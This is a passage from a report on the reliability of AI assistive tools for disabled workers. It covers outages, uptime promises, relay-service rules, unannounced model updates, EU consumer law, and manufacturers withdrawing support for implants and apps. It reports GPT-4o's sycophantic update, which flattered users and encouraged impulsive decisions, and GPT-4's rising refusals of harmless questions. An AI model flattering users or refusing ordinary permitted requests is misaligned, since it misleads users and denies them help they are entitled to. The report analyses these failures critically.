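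An outside service that an AI assistant depends on can fail for much longer than the model itself does. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude's tools for Microsoft email and calendars had returned errors on many requests for more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. A worker with ADHD who relied on Claude to sort messages and plan the day would have lost that help, even if the model was answering other questions normally.

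Users cannot see some of the systems that an AI service depends on. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* distinguishes the visible product from the systems that handle sign-in and capacity, the cloud computers underneath, and the web services that connect users to them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in running language models alone into four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. In many of these cases, users see the same error message and cannot tell whether to wait, sign in again or switch to something else.

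### What companies promise their customers

Published uptime figures record past performance. Companies normally promise future uptime through a service level agreement, which they tend to offer to business customers. Atlassian, for example, which is not an AI developer, commits to 99.9% uptime for its Premium cloud plan and 99.95% for Enterprise.

A customer who thinks that Atlassian has missed the target must submit a complete claim within 15 days of the end of the month. If Atlassian's own monitoring, the only evidence that counts, confirms the failure, the customer receives a credit towards a future bill. This system favors customers who keep good records, and the credit depends on what they paid rather than on what they lost. The deaf applicant whose captions failed for half an hour during a job interview would get nothing, because an outage of that length falls within the monthly allowance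 of a 99.9% target. Even if the outage had qualified, a 10% credit on a $20 subscription would be $2, against an expected loss of $2,000.

Consumer plans for online services usually promise no particular uptime, so subscribers have no credit to claim after an outage. This especially affects disabled workers, because so many of them use AI that their employer did not provide. Those who pay for a personal subscription rely on it for work but do not have a business contract. If an app runs on a developer's API, the app maker could collect a credit for an outage without passing it on to the worker or explaining what happened.

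Service credits give a supplier some reason to avoid failures, but even better credits would not solve the main problem, because they arrive after the failure and a job applicant needs captions during the interview. Someone who loses their only means of reading a document may benefit more from a quick switch to another tool than from any refund the supplier is likely to offer.

### The standard for telephone relay services

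US regulators take a different approach to telephone relay services. In traditional relay, a deaf or speech-disabled caller types to a communications assistant, who speaks the words to the other person and types the reply. Other forms use sign language over video, or an assistant who repeats the words of someone whose speech is hard to understand.

The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) *Mandatory minimum standards* (2021) requires traditional relay services to operate 24 hours a day, every day, and to answer 85% of calls within 10 seconds, except during a network failure. Relay facilities must have backup equipment equivalent to an ordinary telephone exchange's, including an uninterruptible power supply for emergencies. CustomsMobile's *Title 47* (2026) still listed this section of the rules in February 2026, though the FCC may have changed details since 2021.

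The rule on answer speed avoids a major weakness of uptime by measuring how long callers wait. A relay service that answered every call after five minutes would have perfect uptime but would break the rule. An equivalent for AI might require that 95% of picture descriptions begin within a few seconds, or that captions appear soon enough for a deaf person to join the conversation. The right limit would depend on the task, as it does in relay, where the FCC (2005) adopted a separate speed rule for video relay.

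An older copy of the relay rules, hosted on the legal website Chan Robles, requires speech-to-speech relay providers to offer to keep a list of the names and numbers each user calls, and to transfer it to any new provider. People with speech disabilities should not have to dictate their contacts again because they changed companies. The same reasoning applies to a disabled worker's stored instructions for an AI assistant.

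The relay rules show that a regulator can define reliability by what a disabled user experiences, without demanding that nothing ever fails. Copying them wholesale would still be a mistake. Relay is a distinct service for people with hearing or speech disabilities, and US telecoms companies contribute to a fund that pays its providers. A general chatbot serves many people for many purposes, and no comparable fund pays its developer for assistive uses. A start-up with three employees also could not staff a round-the-clock service.

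### Commitments that developers could make

The most direct commitment would be an uptime target for functions that disabled people commonly rely on, such as describing images, captioning speech and reading text aloud. The developer would count an answer that came too late as a failure, report uptime during working hours separately, and measure every step from signing in to receiving the result. It could measure these functions for all users, so it would not need to know who is disabled.

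Measuring uptime would be cheap for a large developer, which must already monitor errors and delays to run its service. Meeting a high target would cost more. Going from 99.5% to 99.9% means eliminating four fifths of the downtime, which may require spare computers that sit idle most of the time and slower, more careful releases. A company might also meet the target by changing what it counts as downtime instead of improving the service, so an outside body would need to test the function or check the logs. A sensible first step would be for developers to publish their uptime figures, with a target set once those figures show what is achievable.

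When capacity is short, a developer could also give priority to assistive uses. The electricity registers described earlier are a precedent. Suppose a fault leaves a service able to handle only 80% of normal demand, and registered users make up 1% of that demand. If the developer serves them in full, it can still serve 79.8% of everybody else's requests, compared with 80% if it gave no one priority.

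If a developer gives registered disabled users priority when its service is overloaded, those users would have to disclose a disability to a technology company, and people without one might register to get faster answers. Requiring medical proof would deter cheating but would also exclude people who have no diagnosis or cannot pay for an appointment. The developer could instead give priority to certain kinds of requests, for example by keeping live captions running while delaying video generation. This would protect privacy better but target disabled users less precisely. Neither method helps when the whole service is down or nobody can sign in.

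Outage notices are the cheapest item on the list, and they need improvement. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's status page was unreachable for some users for about three hours because of an invalid security certificate. Anthropic's *Uptime History* offers alerts by email, text message and several other channels, but its sign-up form uses reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. Such tests have often obstructed blind people. The notices also tend to name models, as in "elevated errors on requests to Claude Opus 5", which a programmer would understand but a user of a picture-description app who has never heard of Opus would not.

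An accessible notice would appear inside the app as text that a screen reader announces at once. It would include the name of the failed function and advice on whether to wait or switch to another tool. App makers would have to write part of it, because they know which functions depend on which model. Users should be able to limit alerts to the functions they use, since too many could become a nuisance. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck. A worker who hears within a minute that image descriptions are down can ask a colleague for help before a meeting starts.

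The most ambitious commitment would be a small fallback model stored on the user's own phone or laptop, which can work during an outage at the developer, a cloud company or the internet provider. Notebookcheck reports that some language models now fit on an iPhone, while Meta's free Muse Glimmer needs a computer with at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These models are less capable than the large ones, and they use storage and battery power. Many disabled people cannot afford the hardware that the better on-device models need. A developer may also be unwilling to put its own model on customers' devices, though an app maker could use one that another company has released.

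A fallback can be worthwhile even if it is much worse than the main tool. Under the rough account of harm set out for wheelchairs, its value depends on how much of the harm it prevents. A service with 99.5% uptime is down for 10.8 hours in 90 days. If a local model prevents 80% of the resulting harm, the remaining harm is equivalent to 2.2 hours without any tool, the same as with 99.9% uptime and no fallback. A local model could plausibly do this for reading printed text or captioning clear speech, but probably not for describing a complicated chart.

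When an app switches to a weaker local model during an outage, a blind worker may act on a description that is fluent but wrong. With an error message, the worker would at least know that there was no description. The app should therefore announce when it has switched and decline tasks that the local model does badly, such as reading the dose on a medicine label.

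## Changes in how an AI tool behaves

An app that switches to a weaker model during an outage can at least announce the change. Developers also change the systems behind their products when there is no outage, sometimes without telling anyone. The service still responds, so its uptime stays at 100%, even if it has become worse at the one task a blind worker needs it for.

### How a tool changes while its name stays the same

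When a worker sends a picture to a chatbot, the product adds hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, about matters such as tone and length. It may then route the request to one of several models. That model runs on the developer's servers and generates a description or a refusal, depending partly on its training. The developer can change any of these steps without changing the name shown on the screen.

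Replacing the model is the most thorough change. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training, so a person who chose "GPT-4o" in June 2024 and again in April 2025 was using two different systems. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 10 February 2026 without changing its name.

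A developer can change an AI tool's behavior overnight by revising its hidden instructions, without retraining it. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that this and other changes to the instructions made the tool worse at coding. A similar limit in an image-description app could cause it to leave out a diagram's labels, and a blind user would not know they were missing.

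Routing can also change which model answers. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources*, ChatGPT may move a complex request from its fast default model to a slower one that reasons for longer. If OpenAI changed what counts as complex, the same flow chart might go to a different model from one week to the next, and users could only guess when this happened. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying customer complained that a named model had begun to behave like a faster fallback around 1 September 2026. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage at that time, but the customer said the problem continued after it ended. Nobody has confirmed the customer's explanation.

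A model may also start refusing requests it used to accept. A worker whose tool starts refusing to read medicine labels has lost that function completely, even though the tool still works for everything else.

Finally, server faults can change a tool's answers even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Anthropic, which runs Claude on three types of chip, had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, a bad setting corrupted the text as the model produced it, and an error in a compiler (the software that translates the model's calculations for the chips) affected the choice of words. One person could have received a damaged answer to a question that the same model answered normally for someone else.

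### Change, variation and steady inaccuracy

A worker may get a worse description than last week even if none of these changes has occurred, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same picture can produce different descriptions an hour apart. A tool can also be consistently inaccurate. If it misreads one flow chart in ten in both March and June, the worker may fairly complain about its quality but can learn to be careful with flow charts. A regression is harder to guard against because errors can appear in material the tool used to describe reliably.

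Researchers can separate real changes from random variation by asking each version the same questions more than once. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7% for June, so chance alone could not plausibly explain the change between versions.

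A tool's answers can change more than its accuracy score does. Between its March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The 4.2-point drop is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. Since these two shares can't total more than 12.2%, between 4.2% and 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong. Some of these new errors would be random variation. Still, someone who had learned which questions the March version could handle could have met more unexpected errors than they would expect from the drop in the score.

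### The 2023 study and the reply to it

Chen and colleagues became known for a different test, in which they asked both versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51.1% in three months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but by June GPT-4 had stopped showing any steps and just answered yes or no, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four.

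In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Cheaper training later affects which of those abilities show up in response to a given prompt. They also found a flaw in the test, which then contained only prime numbers. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer.

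The figures above come from the revised paper, which includes 500 non-prime numbers, and GPT-4 still does much worse in June. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so half or more would have been even or divisible by five, and the March version could identify those as non-prime. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded these easy cases by leaving out every number with a factor below 30.

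The code-writing test shows more clearly why the dispute matters to users. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% in March. The tool had therefore improved for people who read the code and copied it by hand, but it had mostly stopped working for people whose software passed the answer straight to another program. Some blind programmers build tools of this second kind, and the model's remaining ability to write working code would not help them much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in how a model behaves can have a very similar effect on users to a loss of ability.

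Large drops were not typical even in 2023. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers on 21 sets of language tasks, some of them daily, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the changes it found were below 5%. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. These models are now obsolete, so Chen and colleagues' study doesn't show how accurate today's models are, but it did show that a service can change substantially in three months under the same name.

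### Faulty updates in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from the developers, who have published accounts of updates and faults that made their products worse.

| Change | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: overly agreeable GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
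| Anthropic: memory bug | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Anthropic: instruction to be brief | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 days |

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, gives the dates of the server fault. The fault affected only a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first. According to InfoQ, the share was 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

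OpenAI's faulty update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

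Anthropic also had trouble detecting its own faults. In 2026, complaints about Claude Code at first looked like normal user feedback. Each change affected a different group of customers at a different time, and not all Anthropic staff were using the public version of the product. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the memory bug wiped the record of Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests. Weeks of testing had also found no regression from the instruction to be brief. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing the system prompt's lines one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one test.

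Neither company reports testing whether these changes affected disabled users in particular. Both companies describe faults that large numbers of ordinary customers noticed and complained about, which are the kind a company is most likely to find.

### When the user cannot check the output

One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey of AI users asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user recognised the mistake and now confirms such information with a human. Nothing links the error to an update, and the tool may always have been bad at reading tubes. However, the user caught the mistake only because they knew what they were holding. If it had been a bottle of tablets with a dose of one a day, the same answer would have sounded normal.

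Shock and Silverman also quote a blind job applicant from the survey whose automated test asked for decisions based on pictures. The applicant had ChatGPT describe them, through Siri, but the descriptions "kept changing", and the applicant suspects that this contributed to not getting the job. The cause is unknown, but it could have been ordinary variation between answers, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed anything during the test. A sighted applicant could have checked the descriptions against the picture, while this applicant knew only that they could not all be right. If ChatGPT had given the same wrong description every time, the applicant would have had no sign of an error.

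Silverman and colleagues report that an update changed how one respondent's screen reader and voice assistant worked. This happened during an emergency, and the respondent called it "extremely stressful."

The survey also suggests that users judge a tool more harshly when they can catch its mistakes. Among people who used AI to describe images, 56.3% of disabled users rated the descriptions as mostly accurate, compared with 46.4% of nondisabled users. For captions, 50.5% of disabled users chose that rating, compared with 58.5% of nondisabled users. Silverman and colleagues think disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in descriptions. The two groups may also have used different tools for different pictures.

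Yet disabled users were more likely to say that a mistaken description had harmed them. Of those who used AI descriptions, 91 disabled people (about 19%) and 15 nondisabled people (about 9%) reported such harm. The percentages are rough calculations from the survey's other figures, and the counts include only mistakes that people eventually discovered.

A regression is especially harmful here because it makes the user's experience with the tool out of date. Blind software professionals have learned to trust descriptions of tables more than descriptions of flow charts. If an update makes the tool worse at tables, a sighted colleague will notice within a few days and become more careful, but the blind worker will carry on as before. By the earlier calculation for people who can only trust a tool or ignore it, trusting a tool that is 95% accurate is worthwhile as long as an error does less than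 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If accuracy falls to 90%, that limit drops to nine times. For a task where the ratio is 12, the update means the worker should stop trusting the tool, but the worker has no way of telling that it has changed.

### Why small groups' losses are easy to miss

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version is worse at describing pictures. Testers give each version *n* pictures and count the correct descriptions. If the shares of correct descriptions are *p₁* and *p₂*, the difference between them, measured in standard errors, is:

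*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]*

A standard error is how much the measured difference would typically vary by chance if the testers repeated the exercise with new pictures. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously when it is at least 1.96 times the standard error.

If true accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the number of wrong descriptions doubles. With 200 pictures per version, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so a five-point fall is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the threshold. The measured fall varies by chance, so the testers would detect the regression a little less than half the time. With 1,000 pictures per version, the fall is about 4.3 standard errors, and they would almost never miss it. About 430 pictures per version would give them an 80% chance of detecting it.

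This assumes that the testers are looking at the kind of pictures blind users send. If requests from blind users make up 1% of a general test, a five-point fall in the score on those requests lowers the overall score only from 95% to 94.95%. A developer would need about 1.5 million test items per version for a drop that small to reach two standard errors. In practice the test would not detect it, and the developer could honestly report that quality had not changed.

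Testers can detect a decline in accuracy more reliably by giving the old and new versions the same pictures. Suppose that, of 200 pictures, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and gets two right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by five points. Only the 14 pictures on which the versions differ matter to the comparison, and a split of 12 to two is about 2.7 standard errors from the even split expected if the versions were equally accurate. Testers can also check whether the 12 pictures are mostly of one kind, such as flow charts.

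An individual worker cannot realistically do this from experience. At 10 descriptions a day, collecting 200 from the new version would take four working weeks, and a sighted person would have to check them all.

### Commitments that would help

Tests built with disabled users would do the most good, because blind users cannot be expected to report errors they cannot perceive. Anthropic thanked customers for detailed reports that helped it find the faults of 2025, but a developer that relies on complaints may not learn of errors in image descriptions for a long time. Silverman and colleagues recommend that developers test AI products with a diverse group of disabled users and make sure updates are accessible from the day of launch. For image description, blind workers could choose the kinds of picture and decide which errors matter, and sighted checkers could write the correct answers. If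 each answer takes ten minutes to write and checkers earn $30 an hour, 2,000 pictures would cost $10,000, and the developer could reuse most of them for every later update. It should keep some of the pictures secret, because it may otherwise train its models to pass the test.

A three-person app company might find even this expensive, but it could share a set of pictures with other app makers or rely on results the developer publishes for each function.

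Pinned versions would let workers postpone a change until they had time to try it. They are standard for businesses that use an API, but consumers get them only in a limited form. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the old one for three months and free users could not, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from its newest models. Paying users could keep Canvas for a while by choosing an older model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. Disabled workers who cannot afford a subscription have to adapt as soon as a change takes effect.

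Pinning a model does not keep the whole product the same, however. Two of the models affected by Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 stayed the same while the instructions and settings around them changed, so a consumer who had pinned Claude Opus 4.6 would still have had a worse tool. Those changes did not affect the API, but the server faults of 2025 did, and no pin could have prevented them. A useful pin for consumers would have to cover the hidden instructions and default settings as well as the model. It would also let a blind user send the same picture to the old and new versions and compare the descriptions. If the descriptions disagreed, the user would have a reason to ask someone, though matching descriptions could still be wrong. Silverman and colleagues call for ways to confirm an AI's output, and this comparison would be an easy one while both versions are running.

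Advance notice is the least burdensome measure. OpenAI did not announce the faulty GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce subtle updates too and explain their known limitations. The content of a notice matters as much as its timing. In its note on the February 2026 update, OpenAI told users to expect answers "more measured and grounded in tone", which doesn't help a blind worker decide whether to test the tool on diagrams again. A better notice would list the functions that disabled people commonly use and give test results for each from before and after the update. Even that notice would not warn users about faults the company had not found.

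The best protection against these changes is a quick rollback to the previous version. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours once the company had decided to withdraw its update. In the other cases, most of the delay came before the decision to roll back, while Anthropic was working out what was wrong or whether customers minded. Anthropic chose to lower the default amount of reasoning and could have reversed that choice at any time, but it lasted longer than any of the bugs. A promise to roll back quickly therefore needs a trigger that does not depend on the company changing its mind. For instance, the developer might promise to restore the old version within a day of confirming a regression in reading text aloud, unless the old version is unsafe.

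OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that "a single default can't capture every preference". User-controlled settings can help with this. A blind worker, for example, might use one to ask for all the text in a picture, word for word, however long. But many people never change their settings. After Anthropic lowered a default setting, most users stayed on the lower level even though the company added notices and made the control easier to find. Settings will therefore mainly help people who already know what they need. They should also persist through updates, so that a new hidden instruction to be brief does not override a request for the full text.

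### Urgent safety fixes

All of these commitments could slow down a change that has to be made fast. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's hidden instructions to make the model less sycophantic, without warning users. This was plainly right, because a rule requiring 30 days' notice would have left people for another month with a chatbot that encouraged impulsive decisions. Anyone who had pinned the faulty version might have kept it even longer.

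Safety changes can also take away things that disabled people need. Chen and colleagues found that a well-known trick for getting round GPT-4's restrictions produced direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. Over the same months, the share of ordinary opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The study does not show that one change caused the other, but a model that becomes more cautious in general is likely to refuse some harmless requests. GPT-4's refusals also shrank from a paragraph of reasons in March to a one-line apology in June, which gives users little help in rephrasing a request.

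Suppose a developer learns that stalkers are using its image tool to identify strangers, and that evening blocks all descriptions of people. A blind manager who relies on the tool can no longer tell who is frowning in a video meeting. The developer was entitled to act at once, but it only needed to stop the tool from naming strangers, and could have let it keep describing faces and gestures.

An exception for urgent fixes should therefore let the developer skip advance notice, but still require it to notify users. The developer can tell users the same day what has stopped working, run the accessibility tests within the week, and then narrow the fix if it has blocked too much. The exception should not cover changes of style, such as OpenAI's shorter bullet-point lists, because a month's warning of them would not have put anyone in danger.

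### What EU law gives consumers

The European Union already regulates changes of this kind. Directive (EU) 2019/770, on contracts for digital content and digital services, has applied since 1 January 2022. Article 19 covers services that a trader supplies over a period of time, and allows the trader to modify them beyond what is needed to keep them in line with the contract only if:

- the contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it;
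- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the trader informs the consumer of the change clearly.

If the change causes more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days from the notice or the change, whichever is later, to end the contract free of charge. This right does not apply if the trader lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract's requirements. The directive therefore gives companies an incentive to offer consumers a pinned version.

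The trader can still make urgent repairs, because Article 19's conditions don't cover security updates needed to keep the service up to standard. If a bug makes the service worse than the contract or the law requires, separate rules let the consumer demand a repair and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract. For a continuous service, the trader has to prove that the service met the standard.

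The directive has serious gaps for a disabled worker, though. It protects consumers, defined as people acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Someone who pays for a chatbot they need for their job may not qualify, and member states decide how to treat contracts with mixed purposes. A person who uses a free service is covered if they provide personal data in return, but not if the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements.

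It is also unclear whether a loss that affects a few users would count as more than minor. The directive's preamble says this should be assessed objectively, based on the service's nature and purpose and on what is normal for services of that type. A company could argue that slightly worse descriptions of diagrams are minor in a general chatbot. A blind customer could reply that describing images is one of the main things such chatbots now do. The customer's argument seems better, but they would first need evidence that the descriptions had got worse.

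Even a customer who wins gains only the right to leave and a refund for the unused part of any prepaid subscription. That is a fair remedy for someone who can go to a competitor, but a worker who has spent months learning which of a tool's descriptions to trust would have to start again with another tool. Three more months of the old version would often help that worker more.

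## When a manufacturer withdraws support for a device

The right to cancel a contract helps very little when the supplier stops supporting the product altogether, as several implant makers have done. Their patients cannot switch products as easily as chatbot users can, so these cases show most clearly what people lose when support ends and what could have protected them.

### Second Sight and the Argus II

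Second Sight Medical Products, a California company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by a genetic disease of the retina. Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), a radio report made with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, explains how it worked. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 dots. The glasses transmitted the pattern to electrodes in the eye, and the user saw patches of light and dark. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, could make out people's movements and the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

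Surgeons implanted the Argus II in 388 people worldwide, including clinical trial participants. *Aligning visual prosthetic development with implantee needs* (Nadolskis, Turkstra and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure from Second Sight's successor.

In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it would stop making the Argus II. It promised the same level of support and continued help from a full team of specialists, and said it had secured future supplies. In March 2020, it ran out of money. It laid off 80 of its 108 employees, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves.

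Second Sight did not tell users about any of this. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, heard rumours and phoned his vision therapist, who had just lost her job. Other users found out when they had a medical problem and nobody at the company answered the phone. Second Sight may have meant what it wrote in 2019, but with even a few weeks' warning in early 2020, users could have asked for spare glasses and their doctors could have got written answers about the implant.

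Users could replace broken glasses or processing units until Second Sight's limited stock ran out. The company wrote to them about this stock only after reporters began investigating. Nobody could repair the implant itself, so if it failed, a user could either leave it in the eye or have a surgeon remove it.

The loss of information also caused harm. Doerr's dentist was afraid to X-ray him, and the company helped only after a campaign of calls and emails. When his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe.

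In the most dramatic failure in the report, Barbara Campbell's implant beeped and shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway in 2013, and it never worked again. Second Sight was still supporting the device then, so the failure is evidence that the implant could be unreliable, but not evidence of the effects of withdrawing support.

The Argus II may also have mattered less to daily life than the news coverage suggests. Nadolskis and colleagues asked six people with Second Sight implants, four of them with the Argus II, how often they used the implant for 12 kinds of everyday activity. The most common answer was "never", though one person used it every day. Some found a cane faster and more reliable. The sample is very small, and the interviews probably took place after support had ended, which may have discouraged use. Still, some users had probably stopped using the implant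 before Second Sight ended support. They would still need to know whether a scan was safe, because the implant remained in their eye.

In 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, whose shareholders received 77% of the combined company. MedTech Dive reports that the new company, Vivani, concentrated on weight-loss implants. Its vision business, Cortigent, later had seven employees and acknowledged that the layoffs had made it harder to support existing users. In 2026, Neurotech Reports described a plan to merge Cortigent with Nasdaq-listed ClearOne. Cortigent has put its effort into a different product, Orion, which stimulates the brain instead of the eye, and now hopes to test it on about 60 patients.

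### What counts as abandonment by a maker

Researchers who study implants use "abandonment" to mean a manufacturer leaving patients without support, not a user's decision to give up a device. The two senses are easy to confuse. In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues (2024) predict that patients will increasingly be left without support, but one of the two sources they cite for this is Phillips and Zhao's 1993 survey, which was about users' decisions.

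Okun and colleagues searched 734 articles, found seven that dealt with the problem, and drew up a definition in a group of 11 people, two of whom had implants. They count any of the following as abandonment:

- The people responsible do not tell patients, when seeking their consent, what plans exist for medical, technical or financial support during and after a trial.
- They do not provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
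- They do not deal with immediate needs, such as an infection or reprogramming, and this may endanger the patient or make the device less effective.
- A trial fails, patients had not been told what would happen to their access to the device, and the organisers make no reasonable effort to keep it available to those who benefit.

The organisers of a failed trial can avoid abandoning participants by warning them in advance that the trial may stop, telling them when it does, and directing them to other treatment.

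Second Sight's conduct in 2020 fits the third item well, since Doerr could not get an answer about an urgent scan. The second item is harder to apply because it doesn't specify how much support is reasonable, and a manufacturer could limit its duties by putting a shorter lifetime on the label. A 2023 review, *An update on visual prosthesis*, puts the life of the Argus II at around five years, but at least one user had expected to have it forever.

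Several groups have proposed ways to pay for continued care. *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* (Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, 2025) suggests dedicated funds, escrow accounts or compulsory insurance. In escrow, a third party holds money or documents and releases them when an agreed event occurs, such as the maker's insolvency. The paper also recommends that makers deposit designs and software plans in secure repositories and have a documented exit strategy for every new implant.

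Two cases show why documents matter. When Autonomic Technologies collapsed at the end of 2019, more than 700 people had its implant for cluster headaches, and their doctors lost access to the software needed to adjust it. Nuvectra, which had supplied spinal implants to more than 3,000 people, filed for bankruptcy the same year. The company that bought its designs made them available in 2021 to any firm seeking approval for a similar device. The release could help other manufacturers, but it came two years after the bankruptcy and did not itself repair anyone's implant.

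Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) argue in the *North Carolina Law Review* that people who benefit from an experimental brain implant should have guaranteed access to it after the trial. Neurotech Reports describes a proposed fund to which such patients could apply for maintenance costs. Both ideas remain proposals. Kouvas and colleagues, two of whom have co-founded companies in the field, acknowledge that nobody has yet analysed past failures systematically, and they worry that more regulation could drive manufacturers away. According to the 2026 review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, the research supports planning for the end of a device but does not establish a universal legal rule.

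Only some of this applies to AI tools. Foulkes and colleagues base their argument on the fact that implants are invasive, lifelong and create dependence. An AI tool may create dependence, but it is neither invasive nor lifelong. A duty of lifelong care would therefore be excessive, but the duties to explain what support exists and to answer urgent questions seem just as reasonable for an AI tool.

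In one respect, users of AI tools are worse off than Argus II users. Byland's implants still worked two years after the layoffs, although Anders Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the Argus II to "bricked" smart devices, which stop working altogether once support ends. An image-description app that depends on the supplier's computers would stop working the day the supplier switched them off.

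### Soundscape

Microsoft did much better when it withdrew Soundscape, a navigation app that used three-dimensional sound to tell blind people about the places around them. Microsoft knew that people relied on the app, and its farewell announcement mentioned blind people who used it to go places and do "essential activities for their lives".

In December 2022, Microsoft announced that it would release Soundscape's code for anyone to use and remove the app from Apple's App Store on 3 January 2023. MSPoweruser quoted the announcement as saying that existing copies would work until the end of June. Microsoft later extended this to 30 August, giving users about eight months' notice. The news upset some users. *Microsoft to Discontinue Its Soundscape App* (2022), published on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, observed that many had come to rely on Soundscape. One person commented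 that they had discovered the app only a week earlier.

Volunteers and corporate teams used the released code to build a replacement, also called Soundscape, and launched it on 31 August 2023. The Thomas Pocklington Trust, a British sight-loss charity, has paid the hosting costs, according to the replacement's website, *Soundscape*. VoiceVista's *Is there an app that helps blind navigate?* describes a second app that is also based on Microsoft's code.

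Microsoft's extension of its June deadline may have spared users two months without a working app, because the replacement did not launch until the end of August.

The successors kept the function available to people who heard about them and installed a new app. It is unclear how many people did, because the accounts come from the successors and no study seems to have followed Soundscape's users. The case also suggests that code alone is not enough to keep such an app working, since the replacement ran on servers that a charity had to pay for.

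### What insolvency does to promises

A company can decide how to end a product while it is solvent, but if it becomes insolvent, it may be unable to keep even a sincere promise of support. According to Doerr, users of disability equipment learn that lifetime support means "the life of the company making the promise".

Second Sight failed to keep its promise of support even though it had not gone bankrupt. It had dismissed most of its engineers and rehabilitation specialists, so few people were left to provide that support. A lawsuit would not have brought back the dismissed staff, because the company had almost no money.

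Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt manufacturer can usually reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. A customer whose support contract is rejected loses the support and can claim damages, but lenders with security over the company's property are normally paid first. If the customer's claim is worth $2,000 and ordinary creditors receive five cents on the dollar, the customer gets $100.

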